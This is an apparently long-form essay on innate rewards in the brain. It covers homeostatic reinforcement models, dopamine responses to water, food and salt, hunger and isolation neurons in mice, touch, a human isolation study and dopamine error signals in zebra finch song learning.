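Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals move away from balance before any need exists. In one experiment, animals got a cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, a learner picks up the same habit because warming up early reduces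 its total deviation from normal temperature over the following day.

The formula predicts choices about gambles less well. At a deficit of 10, a certain 4 units are worth 64, while an even chance of nothing or 8 units is worth only 48 on average. The formula therefore predicts that animals will avoid risk, but the monkeys that gambled for juice in the dopamine experiments preferred the wider spread of outcomes. If a millilitre of juice is too little to matter to a thirsty monkey's body, the formula predicts near indifference to risk, which still doesn't explain the monkeys' preference.

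### What the mouth, gut and blood contribute

Food takes many minutes to change the blood, yet dopamine neurons respond as soon as an animal tastes it. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much the food will change the body's internal state, and computes the reward from that estimate. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy, and why food that goes straight into a vein isn't rewarding, although it meets the need just as well.

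Their best evidence is an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter disconnected this key and introduced a yellow one. For some animals, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they soon switched to it. For others, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and they showed no interest in it. When the experimenter divided the water between mouth and stomach in different proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount. Water delivered to the stomach therefore ended their thirst but did not reinforce the pecking that delivered it.

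The results of Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, are hard to reconcile with this. They imaged individual dopamine neurons in thirsty mice that had five minutes to drink. About 22 per cent of the neurons responded while the mice licked. Roughly ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone, a second wave of activity began in 39 per cent of the neurons. Salty water, which dehydrated the mice, caused no second wave, although they drank similar amounts of it. Plain water caused the second wave even when it went straight into the stomach.

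The researchers then injected various substances and found that the neurons responded mainly to osmolality, the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. Injected water diluted the blood and activated many dopamine neurons, while concentrated salt inhibited them. Changes in blood volume or pressure had much smaller effects.

Mice also learn from this late signal. Grove and colleagues used fluids whose taste and later effect on hydration they could vary separately. The mice quickly came to prefer the fluid that rehydrated them better, unless the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after the mice drank it.

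The animals with stomach tubes may have ignored the yellow key because a delayed signal can raise the value of a flavour but not of a peck made ten minutes earlier. One test would be to put a distinctive flavour in the animals' mouths whenever water entered the tube. If the explanation is right, the taste of a drink predicts its effects partly because the animal has learned the link from the signal in its blood. That would support the view that the innate part of food and drink reward lies mostly inside the body, though Keramati and Gutkin allow that evolution could have supplied some of the estimates.

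Nutrients have a similar delayed effect. When Grove and colleagues put a moderate liquid meal directly into the stomach, 10 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded during the infusion and 13 per cent afterwards, when most of the nutrients had reached the blood. Neurons that responded strongly after the meal also tended to respond to glucose, so sugar can affect these cells without being tasted. But a neuron's response to food in the body was unrelated to its response to water at the same stage.

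Dopamine release also depended on how far the food or water had travelled through the body. Licking caused release in many regions, including the nucleus accumbens. Of the seven regions the team measured, nutrients in the gut raised dopamine only in the basolateral amygdala. Water in the gut raised it in several regions, but not in the nucleus accumbens. Once the body had absorbed the water, dopamine rose for tens of minutes in the ventral tegmental area. Recordings from the nucleus accumbens alone, where researchers have looked hardest for reward signals, would have missed the responses to nutrients and water in the gut.

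Need cannot explain all of food's reward, as anyone who has eaten dessert after a large meal knows. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a term, T, for very palatable food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If T is 20, then 4 units of food are worth −16 + 20 = 4 to an animal with no deficit, so it keeps eating. The simulated animals settle above their set point, which is fairly realistic. But T is a reward for tastiness, independent of need, and the theory does not explain its size, so part of r must again be supplied as an input.

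### Hunger neurons

If the brain uses anything like this formula, some neurons should track the drive. For food, the obvious candidates are neurons in the hypothalamus that produce agouti-related protein (AgRP). These hunger neurons become more active when an animal goes without food, partly in response to hormones. Stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and inhibiting them stops mice from eating.

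In 2015, Chen, Lin and colleagues' group and others recorded from awake mice and found that the hunger neurons went quiet within seconds of a mouse seeing and smelling food (*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, 2016). This often happened before the first bite, and far too quickly for hormones to be responsible, so the neurons do not simply fire until the animal has eaten enough. According to *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* (2019), the response depended on how appetising and rich in energy the food was, not just on its presence. Smell seems to be one of the routes, since *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes a smell circuit that produces a feeling of fullness before a meal.

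These recordings leave it unclear how hunger neurons can make an animal eat if they are silent during the meal. Betley and colleagues argued in Nature in 2015 that the neurons' activity is unpleasant, so animals learn to do whatever stops it. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that study, mice avoided places and flavours they had experienced while these neurons were highly active and no food was present. But the mice did not learn to switch the activity off when they could, and Chen and colleagues got the same result when they gave mice a lever for doing so. Mice would be expected to learn this if the activity were very unpleasant.

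Chen and colleagues instead tested whether hunger neurons can affect eating after they stop firing. They stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food around, then stopped and gave the mice food. The mice ate almost as much as after a night without food. Even a minute of stimulation raised their intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and about half an hour of stimulation produced the maximum effect. A 30-minute gap between stimulation and food weakened the effect only slightly. Stimulating thirst neurons made mice drink at once, but not later.

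The stimulation also changed what the mice liked. Each mouse chose between strawberry and orange gels without calories, and the researchers then stimulated its hunger neurons before it ate the one it liked less. After four days of this, the mice preferred that flavour. In another experiment, mice could press a lever to turn on their own hunger neurons for five seconds at a time. Mice that had first used the lever with food present did so, but mice that had trained without food hardly pressed it.

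These results conflict with Betley's less than they seem to. Betley and colleagues measured the effect of ongoing activity without food present. Chen and colleagues mostly measured the effect that remained after the activity had stopped and food had arrived, which is closer to an ordinary meal. Hunger could be unpleasant while it lasts and still make food more rewarding. Chen and colleagues accept that there may also be a negative signal, which acts mainly before an animal finds food.

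The preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) provides a mechanism for this. Turning on the hunger neurons did not raise average dopamine levels in the nucleus accumbens when there was no food, but it greatly increased the dopamine response when food appeared. It did not increase the response to a plastic tube, and it reduced the response to cocaine. Inhibiting the hunger neurons of hungry mice sharply reduced the dopamine response to food. The researchers conclude that hunger is intrinsically unpleasant but makes eating much more rewarding. The dopamine data support the claim about reward better than the claim about unpleasantness, since the experiments did not measure whether the mice disliked the stimulation.

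The homeostatic formula explains most of these results. Switching on the hunger neurons should act like a sudden deficit. If the drive jumps from 0 to 100, the reward is −100, which fits the avoidance. Four units of food then give a reward of 64 instead of −16, which fits the eating. But the formula can't easily explain why a mouse would press a lever to make itself hungry. An animal that creates a deficit and then removes it by eating returns to its original drive, so its rewards add up to zero, or to less than zero with discounting, because the punishment comes first. Perhaps five seconds of stimulation is too short to be unpleasant, while its effect on appetite lasts. Or perhaps hunger increases the reward of food by more than the fall in drive accounts for. Testing the same mice for avoidance and lever pressing, with identical stimulation, would help distinguish these explanations.

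The effect of hunger on dopamine also depends on learning. When Bacharach and colleagues gave mice unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellets, stimulating the hunger neurons produced a modest dopamine response the first time and a much larger one after the mice had eaten some. Hunger seems to have amplified what the mice had learned about the pellets.

Reward also depends on which need the food or drink would meet. In another preprint, *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons while mice responded to cues for food and cues for water. Many of the neurons responded to both, but stimulating the hunger neurons increased only the response to food cues. So the dopamine signal may not have to identify the kind of reward, if the brain has already adjusted each response to the need that reward would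 meet.

### A salt cue that changed sign

An animal has usually been hungry many times before it is studied, so it could have learned how good food is when it is hungry. Salt is a better test of whether need changes reward without learning, because laboratory rats get plenty of it and have almost never been short of sodium. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) used this to test whether a change in the body could alter the value of something a rat had learned to dread.

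Twelve rats went through at least 50 trials in which a metal lever slid out of the wall with an identifying sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater entered the rat's mouth through a tube. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

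One night, the researchers gave the rats two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium. The next day, they presented the salt lever without the salt solution. The rats went to the lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the solution disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not made them more attracted to levers in general. When the rats later tasted the solution again, they licked their lips. After their sodium recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction.

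Since the rats approached the salt lever at once, at least part of the brain must store something about what the lever predicts, in this case an intensely salty taste. It can then work out how good that would be for the body as it is now. If the brain had stored only a single value for the lever, learned from prediction errors over those 50 trials, that value would have been negative, say −16, and it would still have been −16 the next morning. The rat would have had to taste the salt in its new state, probably several times, before the lever became attractive. The table for food applies equally well to salt, with four units worth −16 when there is no deficit and 64 when the deficit is 10.

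Robinson and Berridge explain the result somewhat differently. They use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which the state of the brain alters the learned value of a cue when the animal meets it again. In the version for salt, the brain adds the logarithm of a factor, κ, to the learned value. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the value stays the same. If the learned value is −2 and the logarithm of κ rises to 4, the cue's value becomes +2. This reproduces the change of sign, but κ has to rise for the salt lever while staying at 1 for the sugar lever. The equation leaves out how the brain matches the cue to the need. Robinson and Berridge think it uses a memory of the salty taste.

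Stored values may still guide some behaviour. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action that produced salt often failed to perform it when they first became short of sodium. They first had to taste the salt while short of sodium. In other experiments, rats did press more on a lever closely associated with salt, perhaps because the lever itself had become attractive. So a new bodily need seems to change the value of a cue at once, but changing the value of an action may take experience.

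Dopamine neurons' response to salt also reverses with bodily need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), dopamine neuron activity fell below its background level when ordinary rats tasted salt. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to such responses. Salt is the best case for the theory because the formula requires the reward to change sign.

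Salt may also be an unusual case. According to the 2019 paper, it is the only food known to its authors that can be either a reward or a punishment depending on the body's needs. Other food keeps some of its reward even when an animal has eaten its fill, whereas the formula predicts that any food should then become a punishment, as in the last row of the table. A version of the formula that fits salt therefore can't simply be applied to sugar.

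### How much of the function this gives

These experiments show what triggers a reward more clearly than is known for any social motive. Inside the body, a fall in the concentration of the blood triggers the reward of water, and the arrival of nutrients in the gut and blood triggers the reward of food. Taste and smell add to these, though it is unclear how much of their reward is innate.

How the brain computes the size of the reward is only partly known. Hunger and thirst neurons adjust the response to food and water, and hormones act on the dopamine cells more directly. Ghrelin, which signals hunger, increases their activity, while leptin and insulin reduce it. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the shape of their drive function because it reproduced familiar patterns of behaviour, not because anyone had measured it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends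 the theory with an account of how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's state, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the approach to diet. The formula still can't predict how much water a particular hungry and thirsty mouse would give up for a gram of food.

The reward signal is largely dopamine, and experimenters have traced parts of the pathway that controls its release. For water, inhibitory cells in the lateral hypothalamus inhibit other inhibitory cells in the ventral tegmental area, which allows the dopamine neurons there to fire. When Grove and colleagues silenced the hypothalamic cells, water in the stomach no longer activated the dopamine neurons. Thirst neurons increased the dopamine response to water but had little effect on dopamine by themselves. Hunger neurons act similarly with food.

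Hunger takes a different route, since the hunger neurons have no direct connection to the dopamine cells. Bacharach and colleagues stimulated six of their pathways one at a time, and the one to the paraventricular hypothalamus, a neighbouring region, had the largest effect on the dopamine response to food. There the hunger neurons release neuropeptide Y, which inhibits a specific group of cells. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) had already linked neuropeptide Y to the hunger neurons' lasting effect on eating. About an hour after stimulation, inhibitory signals reached the dopamine neurons half as often as in control mice. The experiments did not trace the steps between the release of neuropeptide Y and this drop in inhibition.

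Researchers have barely studied how genes build these circuits. Robinson and Berridge's rats had no chance to learn that salt is good for an animal without sodium, so their genes must have connected low sodium to the value of a salty taste. The genes must also have allowed that connection to extend to a metal lever, which no wild rat ever needed to recognise. This is a simple version of the problem posed by the scientist who feels ashamed in front of a colleague, since in both cases an innate reaction has to become attached to something learned. Researchers can use the AgRP gene to find hunger neurons and switch them on, but this does not explain how the neurons grew the right connections.

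## The need for company and touch

Mice that have spent a few days alone treat company much as thirsty mice treat water, seeking a lot of it at first and then gradually losing interest. A thirsty mouse has cells that detect how concentrated its blood is, but no known chemical in the blood signals the absence of other mice. Researchers have recently found neurons in female mice that could produce this pattern of seeking company, and have traced part of the neurons' input to the skin.

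### Isolation and reunion

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, studied adult mouse sisters that had lived together in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. They used females because males tend to fight or mate after isolation. They housed one sister alone for up to five days. On the first, third and fifth days, they put her with one of the others for ten minutes and timed how long the isolated mouse spent approaching, sniffing, grooming or crawling under her sister.

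The longer the mice had been isolated, the more contact they sought. The increase began within hours and levelled off after about five days. One hour of company satisfied the need built up over those five days. Isolation didn't make the mice more interested in objects or more anxious in standard tests, so restlessness or fear alone doesn't explain the effect.

All six strains the team tested showed this rebound. It was weak in two, moderate in three (including the widely used C57), and strong in one, FVB. The team did most of its further work on FVB mice and used C57 mice for comparison.

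They then used miniature microscopes to record from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, while the mice moved freely. Some neurons were active when a mouse was alone, went quiet promptly when her sister arrived and became active again when the sister left. Other neurons did the opposite. The team calls the two groups isolation neurons and reunion neurons. In both strains, the more active the isolation neurons were, the more contact the mouse sought at reunion. The activity of the reunion neurons was unrelated to how much contact she sought. After three days alone, FVB and C57 mice had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but the neurons were more active in the FVB mice.

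In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Dulac describes the circuit as a kind of counter, like the one for hunger. The isolation neurons go quiet long before the need is met, as hunger neurons do, so they cannot drive the behaviour just by firing throughout it.

### Switching the neurons on and off

Liu and colleagues gave the neurons light-sensitive proteins so they could control the cells through an optical fibre. When they switched on the isolation neurons of mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. Switching the neurons on before a reunion also increased contact afterwards, and longer stimulation increased it more. So the effect outlasts the stimulation, as it does with hunger neurons. Silencing the neurons in isolated mice reduced the rebound.

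The mice avoided a chamber where the researchers stimulated their isolation neurons and preferred one where the researchers stimulated their reunion neurons. Stimulating the reunion neurons also made isolated mice seek less contact, but silencing these neurons did not make the rebound larger. The technique may have missed many of them, or the brain may have other ways of registering that a mouse has had enough company. The experiment shows that reunion neurons can satisfy the need for company, but not that they are necessary for it.

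In the homeostatic formula, isolation neurons would track the drive and reunion neurons would help to reduce it. This explains both chamber results. But the formula treats drive as one quantity, while the isolation neurons' connections have separable effects. Stimulating the connections to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant emotions, made the mice avoid the place where this happened but didn't make them more sociable. Stimulating the connections to the part of the hypothalamus that controls appetite made the mice eat less, but they didn't avoid the place or seek company. The urge to seek company depended at least partly on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. A drug that blocked oxytocin receptors during isolation reduced the rebound.

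Being alone can therefore be unpleasant without making a mouse look for other mice. A reward function that only penalized isolation would leave out whatever makes the mouse seek company.

The effect on appetite is less certain. The isolated mice in this study lost weight, whereas those in *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* ate more than usual. Results from females may not apply to males, because Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that the effects of isolation depended on sex and context.

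### How a mouse can tell that it has company

FVB mice go blind from an inherited retinal disease. Liu and colleagues found that FVB mice with restored vision had the same rebound, so sight seems to matter little. The team then split a cage with a slotted divider, leaving one mouse on one side and two on the other. For three days, the lone mouse could hear and smell her sisters but not touch them. At reunion, she sought about as much contact as a mouse that had been entirely alone. Mice with a genetic defect in sensing pheromones behaved normally, which left touch as the sense most likely to matter.

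A drug that dulls touch in the skin made isolated mice take longer to satisfy their need for contact. Soft cloth could partly replace another mouse. The idea came from Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth-covered model of a mother rather than a wire one. After a day alone, FVB mice preferred a tunnel lined with cloth to a bare plastic one. Thirty trips through the lined tunnel, but not the bare one, reduced the contact they sought afterwards. In a separate experiment, the team recorded neurons in mice that had been alone for three days and could run freely through lined tunnels for 15 minutes. The soft touch inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons, although the team recorded only 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons.

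This is good evidence that touch is part of the trigger, but touch may contribute less in C57 mice, which did not prefer the cloth tunnel even after longer isolation. In FVB mice, the neurons responded significantly more to a sister than to an unfamiliar female, a pup or a castrated male. Perhaps the mice had less contact with the other animals, or perhaps the circuit also registers which animal is present.

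The third complication is that mice that lacked certain touch neurons throughout their lives had a smaller rebound after isolation. If the brain treats touch as a sign of company, these mice should always feel somewhat alone and seek more contact, not less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss made the mice less sensitive to their social surroundings in general. The result would also make sense if the need depends on the difference between present and usual contact, because a mouse that has never felt much touch loses little when its companions leave.

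### Rewarding touch, mating and play

Some of those touch neurons can make a place attractive to an animal even when it is alone. These neurons end in hairy skin and respond to gentle stroking. David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology identified them as neurons of pleasurable touch in a 2013 study. Ishmail Abdus-Saboor, who later researched the subject, discusses the study in The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*.

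Leah Elias, Abdus-Saboor and colleagues engineered mice in which blue light on the back switched these neurons on. The Zuckerman Institute's *Origins of Pleasurable Touch Traced from Skin to Brain in Mice* describes the results, published in 2023. The mice lowered their backs as females do when ready to mate, though no male was touching them. They later chose to return to the place where they had received the light. Eliminating the neurons made females much less sexually receptive. The team also traced the pathway from the skin through the spinal cord and brainstem to the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens, where social touch releases dopamine.

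The brain can also override the effect of touch. In *Sexual rejection via a vomeronasal receptor-triggered limbic circuit*, researchers worked with female mice and stimulated inhibitory neurons that connect to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a pathway that a pheromone normally activates. Five minutes of stimulation made the females reject males they met an hour later, and the rejection lasted for a prolonged period.

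In work published in 2024, Anderson's laboratory recorded from mating-related neurons with oestrogen receptors in the same part of the hypothalamus. Their combined activity climbed slowly as a male courted and mated with the female. The activity was higher when she was more receptive, and the pattern came and went with her hormonal cycle. Oestrogen also acts on the medial preoptic nucleus, where the isolation neurons are. *Optogenetic Activation of β-Endorphin Terminals in the Medial Preoptic Nucleus* (Johnson, Hong and Micevych, 2020) reports that oestrogen triggers a release of natural opioids there. This release at first inhibits the mating posture, which is apparently necessary before the female becomes receptive.

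These circuits mostly explain when a mouse will mate, not why mating is rewarding. An innate circuit can produce a posture directly, as dust produces a sneeze, without teaching the animal to seek anything. *Krause corpuscles are genital vibrotactile sensors for sexual behaviours* (Qi, Iskols and colleagues, 2024) showed that structures in the genitals detect light touch and vibration and contribute to sexual behaviour, but this also doesn't establish that the sensations are rewarding. The result for the skin neurons is better evidence about reward, because the mice went back to where the light had been.

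Play is another reward that depends on touch. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that young rats chirp at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, when they play and when a person tickles them. They also approach the hand that tickled them. Rats without a cortex still play, so at least part of the circuit must lie deeper in the brain. In 2023, Michael Brecht's laboratory in Berlin reported finding part of it in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. Many neurons there fired strongly during both play and tickling, and silencing the relevant part of the region disrupted both. Surroundings that made the rats anxious suppressed the neurons' response to tickling.

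This fits Byrnes's view that innate drives come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. But it is still unclear which features of a tickle the midbrain detects, or how rats tell play from a real attack, which also involves a lot of touching.

### Ten hours alone

Researchers cannot switch on isolation neurons in healthy people, and would not be allowed to isolate anyone for long enough to do harm. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) therefore limited isolation to ten hours. Forty healthy, sociable adults aged 18 to 40 each spent that time alone in a room without phones, email or fiction. On another day they went ten hours without food, and on a third they did neither. At the end of each day, they had a brain scan while looking at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers.

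Thirty-six of the 40 participants felt lonelier after isolation than before it. On a scale from 0 to 100, their craving for company averaged 66 after isolation, and their craving for food averaged 80 after the fast. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* similarly reports that food deprivation affected hunger almost twice as strongly as isolation affected loneliness. In Tomova's experiment, people who craved food more also tended to crave company more (a correlation of 0.64). They may be more sensitive to deprivation of any kind, or they may just choose higher numbers on questionnaires.

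The main finding from the scans was that the part of the midbrain containing most of the dopamine cells responded more to food after fasting than after isolation, and more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting. The result for food is fairly solid. The social result was significant only when the researchers looked at the part of each person's midbrain that had reacted most to reward and novelty in a separate task. When they defined the region by anatomy, they found no significant difference.

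The midbrain's response to social pictures was not significantly stronger after isolation than on the ordinary day, either. The clearest change was a weaker response to food after isolation. Tomova and colleagues suggest that deprivation narrows motivation to the missing thing instead of making that thing more attractive.

They also trained a program to distinguish food from flowers using midbrain activity after fasting, then tested it on responses to social pictures after isolation. It was right 54.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On the ordinary day it scored 53.4 per cent, and the difference between the days was not significant. A direct comparison of the activity patterns better supported a resemblance between the two cravings. The experiment is convincing evidence that a day alone makes people want company, but only weak evidence that the midbrain responds to this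 want as it does to hunger.

Each unit of the scan was a cube three millimetres across. If people have isolation and reunion neurons close together in one small nucleus, this kind of scan would average their activity, and a rise in one group could hide a fall in the other. The signal also reflects activity in general, so it cannot show that a particular cell released dopamine. The pictures were learned signs of company, and the participants received no company in the scanner, so the experiment measured the wanting that the pictures prompted, not the reward that company gives.

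### Being touched and being understood

Touch is rewarding to people too, and they have nerve fibres that resemble the mouse's touch neurons. *Social stress and affiliative touch* describes these C-tactile fibres, which lie in hairy skin and respond best to slow stroking, at 1 to 10 centimetres per second. This resemblance does not establish that people also measure company by touch.

But what a person believes about a touch can change its value. According to *The Neurobiology Shaping Affective Touch* (Ellingsen, Leknes and colleagues, 2016), the same touch can go from pleasant to disgusting if other signs suggest that the person giving it is someone to avoid. In an experiment described in *Heterosexual, gay, and lesbian people’s reactivity to virtual caresses*, heterosexual men believed that either a man or a woman was touching them, although it was always a woman. Oxytocin made the touch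 more pleasant only when they thought it came from a woman, a difference that the fibres in the skin could not have supplied.

People can also feel lonely in a crowd, or content when alone. Physical contact may be enough company for a mouse, but people often also want to be understood or esteemed, which depends on what someone else thinks. Touch alone would do little for a person whose friends had stopped listening to him. Tomova's participants were deprived of touch, conversation and the sense that anyone was interested in them all at once, so their craving doesn't show which of these they missed.

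Touch may be the primary reward, and babies may learn to value voices and faces because these accompany it. The divider experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The separated mouse had heard and smelled her sisters for as long as she had touched them, yet hearing and smelling them did not satisfy her need. A learned sign of company might attract without satisfying, like the smell of dinner. If the same were true of people, a phone call should make loneliness worse rather than relieve it. Tomova and colleagues leave open how far contact through a screen can meet a social need.

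### What is known of the reward for company

Gentle touch is at least part of the trigger in FVB mice. It is one of several triggers in people, and the others have no known receptor. The review *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* defines social homeostasis as regulating both the quantity and the quality of contact. The mouse experiments have made good progress on quantity, but "quality" could cover almost everything people care about in a friendship.

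The size of the reward depends on how long a mouse has been alone, and the isolation neurons probably help track this time. Nobody has a formula for this relationship, or even an agreed unit for measuring company. Liu and colleagues measured how long the mice spent in contact, not how much food or water they would give up for it, so the results don't show how much mice value company relative to other rewards.

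Dopamine probably carries some of the signal. Liu and colleagues saw it rise in the nucleus accumbens when mice reunited. The reunion neurons connect densely to the ventral tegmental area, but the team did not show that these connections caused the rise. When they prolonged dopamine's action in the nucleus accumbens, the mice sought more contact. They should have sought less if dopamine signalled that the need was satisfied. Other dopamine neurons, in the brainstem's dorsal raphe nucleus, seem to be involved in the need itself. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, isolation strengthened these cells' response to a first contact with another mouse, and activating them made mice that already had company more sociable.

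Comparing strains is one way to study how genes build the circuit. When Liu and colleagues crossed FVB mice with C57 mice, the offspring could see and still had a stronger rebound than pure C57 mice, so the FVB strain's genes increase the need for company in some way other than by causing blindness. The team also identified genes active in the isolation and reunion neurons, which makes the cells easier to find in other animals. It has not yet identified the genes that make one strain more sociable than another, or explained how a developing brain connects gentle touch to these cells.

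## Innate rewards for learned things, from birdsong to approval

Touch reaches a mouse's brain through the same nerves all its life, so genes can connect those nerves in advance to the cells that detect the company of other mice. Genes cannot do this for a scientist's idea of a colleague she admires, because that idea depends on whom she has met. Yet she is pleased when he praises her and hurt when he shows contempt. People may learn to find approval rewarding, as they do with money, or an innate mechanism may be able to attach a reward to an idea that a person forms only years after birth.

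Songbirds seem to have a mechanism of roughly this kind, and experimenters can measure its output. A male zebra finch copies his song from an adult male, his tutor. He has usually memorised the tutor's song by the age of 35 days, and he then practises until about 90 days, when his own song settles. He gets no food for singing well, and whatever reinforces a good rendition depends on a song he had to learn.

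### Mistakes that a finch did not make

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made adult finches hear errors in their own singing. They compare the bird's problem to practising the piano, where an A-sharp is right or wrong for its place in the piece rather than good or bad in itself. They chose one syllable of each bird's song and, in about 44 per cent of renditions, selected at random, played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over it through a loudspeaker. In the other renditions, the bird heard what he had sung.

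The team recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 birds. Seventeen of the neurons responded to the distortion, including 13 of the 14 that the team had shown to connect to Area X, the part of the striatum that birds need to learn song. About 60 milliseconds after the distortion began, these neurons' firing fell by an average of 75 per cent. When no distortion came, they fired 77 per cent more than usual at the point in the song where it might have come.

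If a clean syllable is a pleasant surprise to a bird that expects distortion about half the time, it should be less of a surprise when distortion is rare. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about 49 per cent of the time and another about 20 per cent. If a clean syllable counts as 1, a distorted one counts as 0, and the probability of distortion is p, the bird should expect 1 − p. A clean syllable then gives a prediction error of p, and a distorted one gives −(1 − p).

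| | Syllable distorted 49% of the time | Syllable distorted 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: predicted error | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| Clean: measured change in firing | +67% | +22% |
| Distorted: predicted error | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Distorted: measured change in firing | −59% | −63% |

The responses to clean syllables fit the prediction well, but those to distorted syllables don't, since the rarer distortion should have caused a clearly larger drop in firing. In mammals, too, the firing of dopamine neurons varies only weakly with the size of a disappointment, perhaps because a neuron that has almost stopped firing can't slow much further.

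The researchers then played the same clean and distorted songs to birds that were not singing, and the neurons responded equally to both. So the distorting sound was bad only as an outcome of the bird's own singing, unlike salt water in the mouth, which might be a punishment in itself. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that bursts of noise that make a finch change the pitch of a syllable can also attract him to the place where he hears them. The paper suggests an anatomical explanation: fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the song system, and those are the ones that carry the song error. If the other neurons drive learning about where to go, the same noise can act as a punishment in song learning and a reward in place learning.

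### Learning the song in the first place

Those birds already knew their songs. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young finches from day 61 to day 100 and measured dopamine release in Area X as 25 syllables developed. They described each rendition of a syllable by 124 acoustic features and calculated how far it was from the version the bird sang as an adult. They compared this distance with the average for the previous 11 renditions.

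Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. The dopamine response depended on the bird's recent performance as well as on the current attempt. This is the prediction error again, with the quality of the match as the reward, r, and the bird's recent standard as the expectation, V. If a bird's recent attempts have averaged 6 out of 10, an attempt worth 7 gives an error of +1. A few weeks later, when his average has reached 9, an attempt worth 7 gives an error of −2.

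Measuring progress against the bird's own adult song doesn't, on its own, show that the bird aimed at a stored model, because if dopamine steers the song, the song will end up wherever dopamine was high anyway. But Kasdin and colleagues also looked at sounds that young birds were copying from their tutors. Dopamine was higher in renditions that contained such a sound than in those that didn't, which is better evidence that the tutor's song sets the standard.

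The study also found that later renditions on the same day tended to move in the acoustic direction that had accompanied high dopamine, as expected if dopamine reinforces song. Kasdin and colleagues say, however, that only switching dopamine on or off during development would prove that it drives the change. Cruder interventions also suggest that it does. Young finches copy their tutors poorly if experimenters deplete the dopamine in Area X, according to the review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026), researchers suppressed dopamine release in adults for a tenth of a second near the transition from one run of syllables to the next, and the birds' settled songs began to deteriorate.

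### Where the standard comes from

The finch's brain has to compute the reward r itself, because no sense organ detects whether a syllable matches a memory. Kasdin and colleagues say nobody knows how the brain stores the tutor's song or compares the bird's singing with it.

Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that one circuit could do both. In their computer model, neurons in a hearing region receive the sound of the tutor's song together with timing signals from the region that will later produce the bird's own song. Inhibition in the circuit adjusts until it cancels the neurons' response to the tutor's song at each moment. If a note excites a neuron by 5 units, the inhibition at that moment grows until it takes away 5, and the neuron falls quiet. When the bird later sings the note correctly, the neuron stays quiet. If he sings something that excites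 it by 8 units, the remaining 3 are an error signal.

The signal could reach the dopamine cells through a hearing region called Aiv, which connects to them directly. When experimenters stimulate this connection during certain notes, adult birds shift their pitch away from those notes. Gong and colleagues tried four versions of the circuit, and the one that learned through inhibitory neurons best matched recordings from adult finches that heard noise over their song or had been deafened. Its error signal could also train a simple program to copy real songs. These results make the proposal plausible but don't confirm it, because the cancelling is supposed to develop in young birds and the recordings came from adults.

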